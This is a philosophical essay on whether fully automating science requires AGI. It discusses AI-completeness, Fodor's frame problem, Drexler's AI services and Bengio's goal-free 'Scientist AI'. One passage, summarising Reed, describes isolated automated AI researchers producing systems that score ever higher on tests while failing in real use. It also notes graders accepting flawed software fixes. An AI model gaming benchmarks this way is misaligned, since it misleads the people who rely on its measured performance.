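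Programming, in Yampolskiy's sense, means turning a description in ordinary language into a program that meets all its requirements, including unwritten ones. For example, a student told to write a noughts and crosses program knows that it shouldn't take an hour over each move. An oracle for programming could pass the Turing Test, because for each remark we could ask it for a program whose reply nobody could tell from an average person's. But people cannot write every program that someone might describe, so programming is AI-hard but not AI-complete. Yampolskiy's example of a program that people might be unable to write was one that passes the Turing Test, which looks less convincing than it did in 2012. A program that quickly schedules any set of exams would also serve as an example, since nobody knows how to write one.

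### From the Turing Test to psychology

Yampolskiy did not classify science. The derivation that follows applies his definitions to it and does not appear in his paper. Suppose we had an oracle for science, a black box that correctly answered any scientific question. A short program could use it to pass the Turing Test:

1. The judge types a remark.
2. The program adds the conversation so far and turns the whole thing into a research question: what would an average adult reply to this?
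3. The oracle answers, and the program sends the answer to the judge.

The program only copies text, so it is fast, and a conversation of *n* remarks takes *n* questions. The replies stay consistent because the oracle is given the earlier ones. If the oracle is right about how adults talk, the judge cannot tell the program from an adult.

What somebody would say next about the weather is a question about human behaviour, and it has a range of right answers. Psychologists would find it an odd research question, because they usually want to know how people in general respond to something, such as a threat or a joke. But it is hard to think of a principled reason for a complete psychology to leave it out. So if psychology is in scope, fully automating science is at least as hard as passing the Turing Test.

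Now suppose that only pure mathematics is in scope. A theorem can be as long as we like, so mathematics avoids the problem that chess has. But a mathematical problem has to contain every fact that its answer depends on, and the right reply depends on facts about people. We could try to write those facts into the premises, perhaps as a complete physical description of somebody's brain, and then calculate the reply. However, we would first need to get that description from the sciences we have just excluded. So this derivation cannot show that mathematics is AI-hard, and it works only if the definition of science includes the study of people.

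Science is not AI-complete on these definitions, because a human oracle cannot solve all of it. The people inside the oracle have only the text in front of them and their own minds. They could not have worked out the mass of the electron without instruments. Much of modern science also takes more calculation than people can do without computers, which Yampolskiy's rule does not allow. Science with psychology included is therefore AI-hard, and it is not AI-complete only because it is too difficult. This is compatible with the generality view, the view that science takes at least general intelligence.

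The derivation also challenges a favourite counterexample of the bounded-skills view, a collection of systems that does all of research and nothing else. If the collection can work out what an adult would reply to anything, a few lines of code will let it chat, advise a shopkeeper about a late delivery and explain to a parent how to sound out a word. It could do these things only in writing and no better than an average adult, but it would still be able to do a great deal besides research.

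### What an oracle leaves out

The derivation treats the science oracle as a black box, so it works equally well whether the oracle is one general mind or ten thousand narrow systems with a program that routes questions among them. *AI-Oracle Machines for Intelligent Computing* (2024) proposes real machines along these lines, in which a conventional program consults a set of AI models, some of them trained for specific tasks. The collection as a whole might have to be general, but no single system in it would need to be, as Drexler argues about the ability to develop new capabilities.

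A judge can learn very little from a conversation about how a contestant is built. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) gives a formal proof that no judge can tell a human contestant from a finite automaton, one of the simplest machines in the theory of computation, even if the judge can solve problems that no computer can. This is plausible for a conversation of limited length, because the automaton could be a look-up table like Maudlin's, and the proof sets no limit on its size.

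The derivation also assumes that we can ask the machine any question. Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, a set of working notes, shows why that matters with the example of a perfect translator of mathematics books. The translator may understand the mathematics deeply, but we still can't ask it to prove a theorem, because it only translates, and its understanding may be of no use for anything else. The notes conclude that no narrowly defined problem can be AI-complete.

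Science is broadly defined, and an oracle for it takes questions about everything. But an automated research system might not be an oracle. It might choose its own questions, publish its results and take no requests, much as Kitano's AI Scientist could search for discoveries without anyone asking for a particular one. Such a system might have enough knowledge of psychology to hold a conversation but no way to hold one. Engineers could presumably add this ability, but how much work that would take is an empirical question, and the derivation assumes that it would take almost none.

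An oracle answers any question in one step, while real research takes time and money. The obvious way for a machine to find out what an average adult would reply is to run a study in which it recruits two hundred adults, shows them the conversation, collects their replies and sends back a typical one. This is a legitimate experiment, and the machine is still doing the research, because the adults are only its subjects, as the yeast was in Adam's experiments. But the study might take three weeks, and the judge would probably infer from the delay that the reply came from a machine.

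We could deal with the delay by assuming a more patient judge or giving the machine a room full of volunteers. The bigger problem is that a machine which gets its replies this way is only borrowing an adult's abilities. The derivation would succeed even if the machine couldn't advise a shopkeeper by itself.

We could block this by requiring the machine to answer without new experiments, but experiments are part of what people mean by science. A defender of the generality view might say instead that running the study already takes a good understanding of people, because the machine has to notice when the volunteers are bored or joking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what research involves, so it needs evidence from research, which the reduction doesn't supply.

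### Asking an automated researcher for AGI

A more direct way to get from automated science to AGI is to ask for it, since building AGI is itself a research project.

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good thought that once a machine was good enough at design, people could have it design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. His better-known later version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), starts from a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines.

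The earlier version, from 1959, is more useful for the question of AI-completeness because its machine only has to be good at design. The 1965 machine is generally intelligent from the start, so that version doesn't show whether something less would be enough to begin the process. Good's argument therefore supports the sufficiency claim but not the necessity claim. If anything, it counts slightly against necessity, since in the 1959 version a narrow machine does one of the hardest research projects there is.

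Good assumed that each machine would be able to improve on the last, but people disagree about whether that would continue for long. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement to a lack of strong evidence. It mentions that the process might stop because new algorithms may become harder to find, or because progress may depend on computing hardware that nobody can expand quickly. But the route to AGI doesn't need an explosion. The improvements only have to continue until they reach AGI, and they could be slow if we drop the word "soon".

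Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, raises a different objection. He doubts that a data centre full of automated AI researchers, cut off from the rest of the economy, would quickly produce a superintelligence good at everything. He thinks AI systems become good at what they get to practise, and that practice needs real problems, which a closed data centre doesn't have. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects the isolated researchers to produce systems that score ever higher on tests but fail in the outside world.

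Much of Reed's argument is about data. For most jobs, he says, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. He compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. He also gives the example of the language model Claude, which can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game *Dominion* but isn't especially good at playing it. Computer code is the main exception, because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. He argues that a better learning algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because even one that learned a thousand times as much from each example would learn nothing without examples.

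He is equally doubtful about simulation. The researchers would need a way to tell whether a simulated restaurant, say, had made their system better at running a real one. He notes that even in software, where checking is easiest, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of software repair. Some of the data may not exist yet. What customers will pay for a new dish depends on preferences they reveal only when someone offers it to them, so no simulator, however intelligent, could have the answer in advance.

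One reply is that people start new jobs without practice and learn as they go, and a machine could do the same. In the discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's defense of the possibility of rapid self-improvement, one of the two makes a similar point about copies of a single automated researcher. The copies would all begin with the same training, but engineers "can and do retrain", and a machine at their level should be able to as well. This assumes a lot as an answer to Reed, because a machine that can retrain for any job as well as an engineer can is already close to AGI, and the question is whether a narrower machine could get there. Reed also doubts that the researchers could develop such a learner in isolation, since they would need a wide variety of real problems to test it on. They might manage with what they have, for example by hiding everything about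 one field from a system and measuring how fast it learns that field, though nobody knows how far success there would carry over to restaurant work.

The best reply to Reed is that fully automated science would include collecting new data, which is most of what empirical scientists do. If an automated researcher needs to know how restaurants work, it can observe some, pay people to record what they do, or open one and see whether customers come back. Reed more or less concedes this in a footnote, where he says that an AI company could build its own factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he replies that this would be slow and expensive. He is probably right, but that is a reason to doubt that automated science would produce AGI soon, and hardly any reason to doubt that it would eventually. Reed also says that he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible.

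Reed's account of how machines acquire skills is a problem for the view that automating science requires general intelligence. If practice on AI research is enough to automate AI research, and the resulting system is still poor at most other things, then at least one science can be automated without general intelligence. A defender of the view could object that such a system would not have automated all of AI research, which includes making a model good at running restaurants. On Reed's account, the researchers in the data centre couldn't do that.

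## Philosophical argument: any fact may bear on a hypothesis

The researchers in Reed's sealed data centre would do badly at restaurant work because they have no facts about restaurants. An older argument, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made about human minds, implies that missing facts could hold back research on any subject, because nobody can say in advance which facts a scientist will need. Fodor was not discussing whether science is AI-complete, but his is probably the deepest argument for the generality view, because it is about how evidence works rather than what scientists do day to day.

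### Modules and scientific evidence

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, divided the mind into modules, such as those for seeing and for understanding speech, and a remainder that does the thinking. In a later summary, *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), he compared a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The module can use only that database and current input from the senses, even if other things the person knows would help. Fodor called this informational encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. They still look unequal after you have measured them, because your visual system can't use your knowledge that they are equal.

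Encapsulation is often an advantage, since perception has to be quick and an animal that saw what it hoped to see would soon die. Many AI systems are encapsulated too. A chess program can't use the fact that its opponent has a fever, and Adam, the robot that studied yeast genes, could not have used a fact about bees.

Fodor thought that reasoning is different. He assumed that people settle what to believe in much the same way as scientists confirm hypotheses, and he held that scientific confirmation has two properties:

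- It is isotropic: any fact that scientists already know may turn out to be relevant to a hypothesis. In Fodor's example, botany constrains astronomy, if only someone can find the connection.
- It is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: how well supported a hypothesis is depends on the whole body of belief, including how simple that body would be with the hypothesis added and how much scientists would have to give up.

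The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) cites the link between solar physics and evolutionary theory as an example of isotropy. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that the sun had most probably shone for less than 100 million years, because no source of heat he knew of could have lasted longer. Darwin thought natural selection had needed far more time, so Thomson's calculation about the sun counted against his theory. Physicists removed this objection in the twentieth century when they worked out that nuclear fusion heats the sun.

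Copernicus's astronomy shows the Quinean property. His sun-centred system, published in 1543, predicted the planets' positions about as well as the old Earth-centred one. Its advantage was that the Earth's motion explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, whereas earlier astronomers had needed a separate device for each planet. But it conflicted with most of the physics of the time, which implied that people on a moving Earth ought to notice the motion. No single observation could settle the matter then, so astronomers had to weigh the simpler account of the planets against its conflicts with their other beliefs.

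Fodor concluded that the systems which settle our beliefs are not modules. His argument can be extended to a machine that does science:

1. To judge hypotheses as science does, a system must be able to use any known fact and to weigh each hypothesis against everything else it believes.
2. A sealed-off specialist can use only the facts in its own database, so it can't judge hypotheses in this way.
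3. A set of specialists can't do so either if they all stay sealed. If one has the facts about the sun and another has the facts about species, neither can notice the conflict.
4. Any system that does all of science must therefore have a part that is not sealed off.

This seems right, but it doesn't establish the necessity claim, that only a general intelligence could do all of science. A system could have access to every known fact and still be unable to do most of what people do. A defender of the generality view might reply that a fact is useless to a system that doesn't understand it, so if any fact may matter, the system has to understand everything. That would require very broad knowledge, but a system can understand a fact about an activity without being able to do the activity. Edward Jenner developed his smallpox vaccine partly from the country belief that milkmaids who had caught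 cowpox did not catch smallpox. He had to understand that belief to use it, but he did not need to be able to milk a cow.

### The frame problem

A system with access to every fact can't stop to consider them all. This difficulty is called the frame problem, and it began as a technical puzzle about robots. Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, trace it to a 1969 paper by the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. When a robot picks up a toy block and moves it, it should infer that its hand is full and that the block is somewhere new. It should not spend time inferring that the room is still the same colour and that its hand has the same number of fingers. The programmer has to block a huge number of useless inferences while allowing the few useful ones, and it is hard to specify in advance which ones are useful.

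Fodor made the problem much broader by asking how any thinker, on learning something new, finds the beliefs it affects without checking every belief. A computer can easily compare a new hypothesis with each of a million facts. But facts often matter only in combination, and a million facts form about 500 billion pairs and 170 million billion sets of three. Kelvin's objection to Darwin needed at least three facts: how fast the sun loses heat, how much heat it could have started with, and how long natural selection takes.

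Fodor argued that heuristics, or rules of thumb that pick out a few promising facts and ignore the rest, don't solve this problem because choosing the right rule is just as hard. Someone who can't decide whether to invest in potatoes might follow the rule of doing what Jones advises. But whether Jones is worth listening to depends on what else they know about Jones, the market and the occasion, so they face the original problem again. Fodor thought psychologists had made almost no progress in explaining this kind of thinking, and he didn't expect much more soon.

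### One mind or a community

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), replied that Fodor credits a single mind with what a community achieved. Thousands of scientists work on a theory over centuries, with instruments, mathematics and journals, and criticise each other's mistakes, whereas common sense is one brain doing its best in a few seconds. Historians also leave out most of science's false starts, such as cold fusion. Pinker doubts that an ordinary person working alone would ever realise that the backward motion of planets is a problem for Earth-centred astronomy. Fodor had anticipated the objection and answered only that human cognition is unlikely to have changed radically a few hundred years ago. As Pinker says, that misses the point, which is the difference between one mind and the whole of science.

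Pinker's reply is convincing as a defense of computer models of individual minds, which was his purpose. It helps the bounded-skills view less, because a machine that fully automates science has to match the whole scientific community rather than one brain. But the reply is also a reminder that no scientist ever had access to everything known. Most knew mainly their own field, and connections between fields emerged slowly as people read, argued and changed fields. If people with limited knowledge can do isotropic science together, perhaps limited machines can too, provided they can learn from each other. Sealed-off modules couldn't do that, because they can't read each other's work in the way an astronomer can usually follow some of a botany paper.

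Pinker answers the potato example by pointing out that people are bad at such decisions. They buy what everyone else is buying, or what a brother-in-law recommends, as they would if they relied on crude rules of thumb. Fodor needed to show that people identify relevant facts more reliably than heuristics would, but he gave no evidence of this.

Pinker also describes a kind of computation that could find relevant facts without a search. In a constraint satisfaction network, each node stands for a possible belief, and links make consistent beliefs strengthen each other and inconsistent ones weaken each other. When a new fact changes some nodes, the effects spread along the links until the network settles. Each step is local, but the resulting beliefs fit together fairly well overall, which is roughly what the Quinean property requires. Such a network can also recall things by their content.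 Thinking of mercury as a liquid may bring water to mind, along with the knowledge that water is liquid only at some temperatures, and this suggests that metals need not be solid. Pinker admits that the existing models had many faults, but argues that Fodor claimed a barrier in principle without considering such models.

### Could anything meet Fodor's standard?

Dietrich and Fields argue that no computer could have Fodor's two properties. Their main reason is that we usually learn which facts were relevant only afterwards. When biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in the early twentieth century, they took it for a rival to Darwin's theory, but the two are now parts of one theory. A system would have to check every fact in the universe to be sure of missing nothing relevant. Any real computer has to skip some facts and might skip a relevant one, so Dietrich and Fields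 count it as encapsulated.

They find the same problem with updating beliefs. You believe it is dark inside your liver, but you probably hadn't thought about it until now. People produce most of their beliefs when they need them, so there is no complete list to check a new belief against. If human thought were isotropic and Quinean, it could not be computation. Dietrich and Fields accept computationalism, the theory that thinking is computation, so they conclude that human thought has neither property.

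If science needed something that no computer could do, AGI running on a computer couldn't automate it either, and science would be impossible to automate rather than AI-complete. Defenders of the generality view therefore have to say that science requires only an approximation of the two properties as good as people manage. This weaker claim is also more believable. In *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary on Fodor's summary, the psychologist John Morton wrote that Fodor believed in an integrity in his own belief system that Morton couldn't find in Morton's own. Scientists can take decades to see how Mendel's work fits with Darwin's, so a machine that takes decades to make a similar connection is doing no worse than scientists do.

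Dietrich and Fields go too far in treating every system that skips facts as encapsulated, because a system can have access to a whole database without reading all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Richard Samuels. A scientist who overlooks a paper today may come across it next year, but the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion will always look unequal, even to someone who knows they are equal.

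Dietrich and Fields propose a mechanism that they call promiscuous. It compares a hypothesis with the obviously relevant beliefs, and sometimes also with beliefs that resemble it only slightly, perhaps in spelling or grammar. Most of these extra comparisons would be useless, but a few would reveal connections that any fixed rule for relevance would have excluded. They only sketch this mechanism, and they don't show that such weak similarities would lead to enough of the connections that matter. They agree with Fodor that analogy is central to creative thought. Psychologists have since studied its role by observing scientists at work.

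### Specialists with a shared store of knowledge

Engineers have no reason to seal specialised systems off from outside information. They could give every system access to one shared store of all known facts, so that a system specialised in evolution could look up the age of the sun. Fodor's argument would not apply to these systems, because they would not be encapsulated in his sense.

Some philosophers of mind have proposed something similar for people. *Moderately Massive Modularity* describes central modules that take beliefs as inputs and produce new beliefs, each processing them in its own way. To accommodate such modules, the philosopher Peter Carruthers weakened the definition of encapsulation so that a module can use some outside information, but not all of it. Pinker likewise thinks of the mind's parts as organs that supply each other and aren't sealed off from one another. The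 bounded-skills view doesn't depend on whether these parts still count as "modules", which is a question of terminology.

A shared store makes the facts available, but a specialist still has to identify which ones to look up. Kelvin's result would go unused until some system looked up how long the sun had been shining. A router could send each new result to the specialists it affects. Fodor objected to a similar proposal about the mind, arguing that deciding where to send information already requires knowing what it is relevant to.

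Pinker replied that simple cues can do much of the routing. In a 1944 experiment, people who watched moving dots automatically saw them as characters helping or hurting each other, so the dots' paths alone were enough to prompt social thinking. Such cues probably work well for familiar kinds of information, but they are less likely to work for a result that matters to a field nobody has connected it with, which is where Fodor's argument is strongest. With a shared store, the case for generality therefore depends on one difficult ability, finding what is relevant. The bounded-skills view can still be true if that ability is itself a bounded skill.

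### Language models and relevance

Large language models seem to have much of this ability. If you tell one there will be no wind tomorrow, it can work out that this matters if you planned to sail to Chicago but not if you planned to drive. The example is Fodor's, and Pinker thought it a poor one because even a very simple program could check the wind before a sailing trip. But nobody has to write that check, or the millions of others like it, into a language model.

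The model stores what it learns in training as a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than as a list of facts to search. The words of a question determine which learned associations it uses. For a model of a given size, producing each word takes about the same amount of computation whether it was trained on a thousand books or ten million. This way of retrieving facts is close to the recall by content that Pinker described, though the design is different. Fodor's claim that nobody has any idea how a computer could bring distant facts to bear is now hard to maintain.

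One could still argue that the models avoid the frame problem because they learn from text in which people have already worked out most of the connections. A model that links the sun's age to evolution may have learned the link from texts about Kelvin. Finding a connection that nobody has written down is a harder test, and only the models' record in research can show how well they do on it.

The Quinean property raises a separate doubt, because a model's weights usually don't change while people are using it. The model can reason about a new result included in the question, but what it learned in training stays the same until developers train it again. Human scientists also update their beliefs slowly and incompletely, so this is a difference of degree.

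On balance, language models handle the frame problem about as well as people do, by approximation and without the principle of relevance that Fodor was looking for. This partly supports the generality view, because the models learned from text on almost every subject. But a developer could limit such a model to suggesting relevant facts to other systems. The model would need very broad knowledge for that job, but it would not need to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

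### What a discoverer needs

Fodor's argument is about which facts science has to draw on, while some current philosophers argue that AI systems lack mental capacities that discovery requires. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, group these capacities into competence in the field, reflection on the limits of one's own competence, and general knowledge of the domain, which may include a world model (an internal picture of how things work). Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini, for example, holds that discovery requires the first two, and Marta Halina objects that the Go program AlphaGo could not transfer its skill to other games.

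Such requirements explain why we credit some finders with a discovery and not others. In 1974 farmers digging a well in China struck pieces of the Terracotta Army, but most people would say that the farmers stumbled on it and archaeologists discovered it. By contrast, the palaeontologists who found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and land animals, had worked out what was missing from the fossil record and searched the Canadian Arctic for years.

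Duede and Friedman's counterexample is the first pulsar, a star that sends out regular pulses of radio waves. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, noticed some "scruff" on the chart from a new radio telescope. She couldn't say what it was or why it mattered, but she kept collecting data, and others later explained its significance. She clearly discovered the pulsar, so Duede and Friedman conclude that none of the three capacities is essential. They propose that discovering something means revealing or bridging a gap in what is known. On this view, we should judge a discovery by what the inquiry achieved, not by the inquirer's psychology.

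The pulsar case may prove less than Duede and Friedman think. Bell Burnell had helped to build the telescope and had studied a great deal of its output, so she was competent at recognising a signal that didn't belong, even if she couldn't explain it. The farmers are also a problem for their account, because the digging exposed something that historians had to explain. Duede and Friedman exclude the farmers because they made the find by accident and so didn't succeed at revealing a gap. But this reason brings back some requirement about what the discoverer was trying to do.

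Even if Duede and Friedman are right, making a discovery is much less than doing all of science, and they don't claim that an AI that makes one is a scientist. Their real example of an AI discovery is FunSearch's rule for packing items into as few bins as possible without knowing which items will come next. The rule packs bins tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use. As usual with FunSearch, people had posed the problem, and posing problems may be the hardest part of science. Duede and Friedman also accept that the three capacities are useful. For instance, a scientist who can explain why a result matters helps others decide whether to spend time on it. A fully automated science would need some other way to do that.

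### Defining the capacities without reference to people

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, take a position between these two. They think building artificial scientists requires recreating traits of the best human ones, even if some traits turn out to be impossible to copy. But they want definitions that apply equally to people and machines, and that a computer can calculate. In seven of their ten questions, they ask how to define understanding, motivation, curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and novelty in this way. In the other three, they ask how machines could teach us what they find, whether the philosophy of science can itself be automated, and what role people would have left.

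Krenn and Champion start from a theory of understanding by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Roughly, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without an exact calculation. For example, someone who understands gases can tell that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside, without working out by how much. The definition requires an ability but no inner experience, so in principle a machine could meet it. But it is hard to apply to a computer, because nobody is sure what should count as not calculating. Krenn and Champion therefore suggest testing whether the machine can teach what it knows, though they admit that this can't be done on a large scale.

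The physicist Iulia Georgescu uses de Regt's work to reach the opposite conclusion in *Science Needs Scientists*. She argues that understanding still depends on human investigators because a theory is intelligible only to those with the skills to use it fruitfully. But she doesn't explain why a machine couldn't have those skills. Her conclusion follows only if understanding has to be human, as Heidari and Mohseni hold.

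If engineers could measure each trait well, the traits would start to look like bounded skills, but the measures so far are rough. Krenn and a colleague asked more than a hundred research group leaders to rate how interesting AI-generated research ideas were. They now have over four thousand rated ideas and still can't explain what makes one interesting.

There are two standard formulas for surprise. Shannon's surprisal measures how unlikely an observation was. Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changes one's beliefs. If *P*(*h*) is the probability of a hypothesis *h* before the observation and *P*(*h*|*d*) is its probability afterwards, Bayesian surprise is the sum, over all hypotheses, of *P*(*h*|*d*) × log₂[*P*(*h*|*d*)/*P*(*h*)]. Any particular sequence of ten tosses of a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring, so its surprisal is 10 bits. But if we already know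 that the coin is fair, the sequence doesn't change our beliefs about the coin, so the Bayesian surprise is zero.

Bayesian surprise is much closer to what a scientist means by a surprising result, but a machine can calculate it only over the hypotheses in its model. In 1862, a machine whose model covered only the sun could not have calculated what Kelvin's result meant for Darwin's theory. A model that covered everything would include Darwin's theory, but the machine would then face the frame problem again, because it would have to work out which of its hypotheses the result affected.

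## Theoretical case for research as a set of separable tasks

Fodor thought nobody could explain how a mind finds the facts relevant to a question. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, thought scientists find them much as people find anything else, by searching with a few rules of thumb. If Simon was right, research requires no special kind of thinking, and engineers might be able to automate each search separately.

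### Discovery as ordinary problem solving

One of Simon's examples was a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred numbers. There are 100^10 combinations, so a thief who tries them at random has almost no chance of opening it. But if each dial clicks faintly when it reaches the right number, the thief can set the dials one at a time and will need about 500 tries on average. Simon thought problem solving generally works like this. The space of possible solutions is far too large to search completely, so the solver relies on signs that one direction is better than another and searches only a small part of it.

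The philosopher Karl Popper held that there is a logic for testing scientific ideas but none for coming up with them. Herbert Simon disagreed, and he and his collaborators wrote programs, such as BACON, that made discoveries by searching. *Artificial intelligence for science* (Battleday and Gershman, 2024) describes these programs as based on the thesis that scientific thinking is ordinary problem solving applied to different and sometimes harder problems.

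This thesis removes one reason to believe the necessity claim, namely the idea that great scientists have a gift unlike anything in everyday thought. But a defender of the generality view can use the thesis too. If scientists use only ordinary thought, they may well use all of it, including common sense and the ability to tell when a colleague is exaggerating. Automating science would then mean automating ordinary thought, which is close to what AGI means.

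The thesis is consistent with both readings. Under it, everything scientists do is ordinary, but they may not do everything ordinary people do. A pastry cook uses only ordinary hand movements, but a machine that makes pastries doesn't have to tie shoelaces. We also need to know how much of ordinary thought research uses and whether the parts can be separated. The thief can set the dials one at a time only because the right number on each doesn't depend on the numbers on the other nine.

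### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that the parts of research can be separated. He calls his model Comprehensive AI Services, where a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program.

Drexler, writing mainly about AI, says that research and development consists of different tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, designing chips and looking after customers, and that none of them requires universal competence. The tasks are loosely coupled, so someone doing one needs to know only a little about the others. Companies already divide work this way. One employee learns organic chemistry while another learns financial management, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. Drexler also describes a translation system made of thousands of small networks, with a manager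 that sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The networks all had the same design but came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning during training.

No single employee in the companies has to know everything, but every employee has a general mind, so the companies aren't evidence that a narrow mind could do any of the jobs. The translation networks are narrow, but they learned their specialities together, inside one system with one task.

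Drexler next separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. If an injury stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, she could still solve problems brilliantly. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a fixed version of it. A system that designs experiments therefore doesn't need to be able to learn French. It doesn't even need to learn more about experiments, as long as some other system can train its replacement. This could be awkward in a project where researchers need what they learn from each result for the next step, but frequent retraining might be enough.

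Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he treats this ability as another service that many systems can provide together. He pictures every possible task as a point in a space and every service as a tile covering the tasks it can do, so many small tiles can together cover the whole space. If a new task falls into a gap between tiles, development services design, train and test a system to cover it. The first request takes a lot of time and resources, but later ones take few resources.

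### AGI under another name

Drexler accepts that the complete set of services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". He thinks this account differs from the usual picture of AGI mainly in that it uses different terms, is more concrete, and does not assume that a general intelligence must be a single agent. Since AGI can be a set of systems, the complete set is not a counterexample to the necessity claim. A counterexample would have to be a smaller set that covers research but leaves large gaps elsewhere.

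The smaller set would still include the development services, because AI research is a science. If asked to run a shop, it could start building a system to do so. It would be generally intelligent from the start by Drexler's definition, because it could develop whatever capability it lacked. The ordinary definition requires already having the capabilities, and the set would not match people at running shops until the new system worked.

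Drexler's definition therefore makes the necessity claim true, since nothing could automate all of AI research without being able to develop new capabilities. This is odd, because he is the best-known holder of the bounded-skills view. But he was mainly arguing against the idea that advanced AI has to be a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals, and he could be right about that even if the necessity claim is true.

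He also assumes more than a defender of the bounded-skills view would want. To show that machines will be able to do every task in AI research, he starts from the hypothesis that advances in AI will let machines do every human task. His argument therefore doesn't show whether machines that could do only some human tasks would be enough.

### Common sense, foundation models and coordination

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) objects that many tasks require general intelligence. Someone planning a defence against a nuclear attack has almost no past examples to learn from. Planners rely on common sense, which they presumably have because they know something about thousands of subjects, from gardening to ballistics. Much research is similar, since a scientist at the edge of a field is often doing something for the first time.

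According to Alexander, Drexler answers that reasoning across many subjects would still be a service. It might require new kinds of AI that have a fairly complete model of the world and can learn as they work, but these systems would not have to be agents. This answer defends his claim about agents but weakens his claim about separate tasks, because a single service with all these abilities is hard to distinguish from AGI, whatever its clients use it for.

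Matthew Barnett, who later defended the generality view with Erdil, thinks Drexler's model also left out foundation models. Drexler published it in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on the language model GPT-2. On Barnett's reading, it implied that developers would train a separate system from scratch for each task, but they now usually adapt one foundation model to many tasks. Barnett illustrates the difference with hypothetical prices. Suppose automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. Automating one task costs $1 trillion either way, but automating ten costs $10 trillion with separate systems and about $1 trillion with a general model. He expects companies to keep making specialised versions, because smaller models are cheaper to run, but to make them from the general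 model.

By itself, this argument about cost explains why engineers would build the general system first, but it doesn't show that they have to. The saving probably arises because what a model learns for one task helps it with others. If so, the tasks have more in common than a list of job titles suggests. Drexler gave a partial reply in 2019, when he wrote that a translation system might benefit from a deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, and still do nothing but translate. Tasks can therefore draw on much of the same knowledge without each system having to do all of them.

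Four years later, Drexler said he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models had shown how one technology could provide many services. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. But he thought his model fit what had happened well, because developers still adapt language models to particular roles through further training and instructions, and he argued that general ability makes it easier to specialise.

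That is a fair description of how people use the models, but it supports the bounded-skills view less than it seems to. When people instruct a language model to review chemistry papers, they limit its job, but the model keeps its other abilities. To find out whether the job needs only a bounded skill, engineers would have to remove those other abilities and check whether the reviews stayed as good.

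The separate tasks still need to be coordinated. Drexler thinks the skills for managing several kinds of work overlap only a little with the skills for doing them, so the manager of a chemical plant need not know chemistry as a chemist does. To assign tasks, he suggests representing each task and service as a long list of numbers, so that similar tasks and services lie close together, and sending each task to the nearest service. The online retailer Alibaba already used a similar method to recommend products, with billions of items and customers.

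This kind of matching is a bounded skill, and it may well work for any task that someone can describe. But while the tasks in a chemical plant stay much the same from week to week, part of research is working out what the tasks are. Drexler himself expected that defining new tasks, and new spaces for machines to search, would depend on human insight "for some time to come".

### A scientist without goals

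*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating understanding from acting, rather than separating one task from another as Drexler does. It describes an agent as having intelligence, goals and some means of affecting the world. Its proposed "Scientist AI" would have the intelligence but no goals, and very little ability to affect anything.

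It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the available data and give each theory a probability. An inference machine would take a question and a possible answer, and use the theories to estimate how likely the answer is to be true. It would keep no memory from one question to the next.

Such a system could also propose experiments with a high expected information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty about the theories that the result is expected to remove. Suppose that two theories are equally probable, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. If one predicts that a liquid will turn red when mixed and the other that it will turn blue, mixing it removes the full bit. If both predict red, mixing it removes no uncertainty. If one theory gives red a 75% chance and the other gives it 25%, the expected gain is about 0.19 bits. Expected information gain is the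 average Bayesian surprise from an experiment, so it also covers only the theories already in the model.

People would then carry out or simulate the experiment, and the system would use the result to update its theories. People would also decide what to investigate, because information gain doesn't measure importance. For example, counting the pebbles on a beach would remove a lot of uncertainty about how many there are, even if the number is unimportant.

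A robotic laboratory could take over the experiments, but this would make the system more like an agent. Bengio and colleagues say that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into its next question. They want to avoid this, so their design stops short of full automation.

It also isn't a design for doing science without general intelligence. Bengio and colleagues write that the system would be non-agentic "not because it lacks general intelligence" but because it lacks the other two parts of agency. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that they don't explicitly define the world model's scope, so it may include people's social and mental lives.

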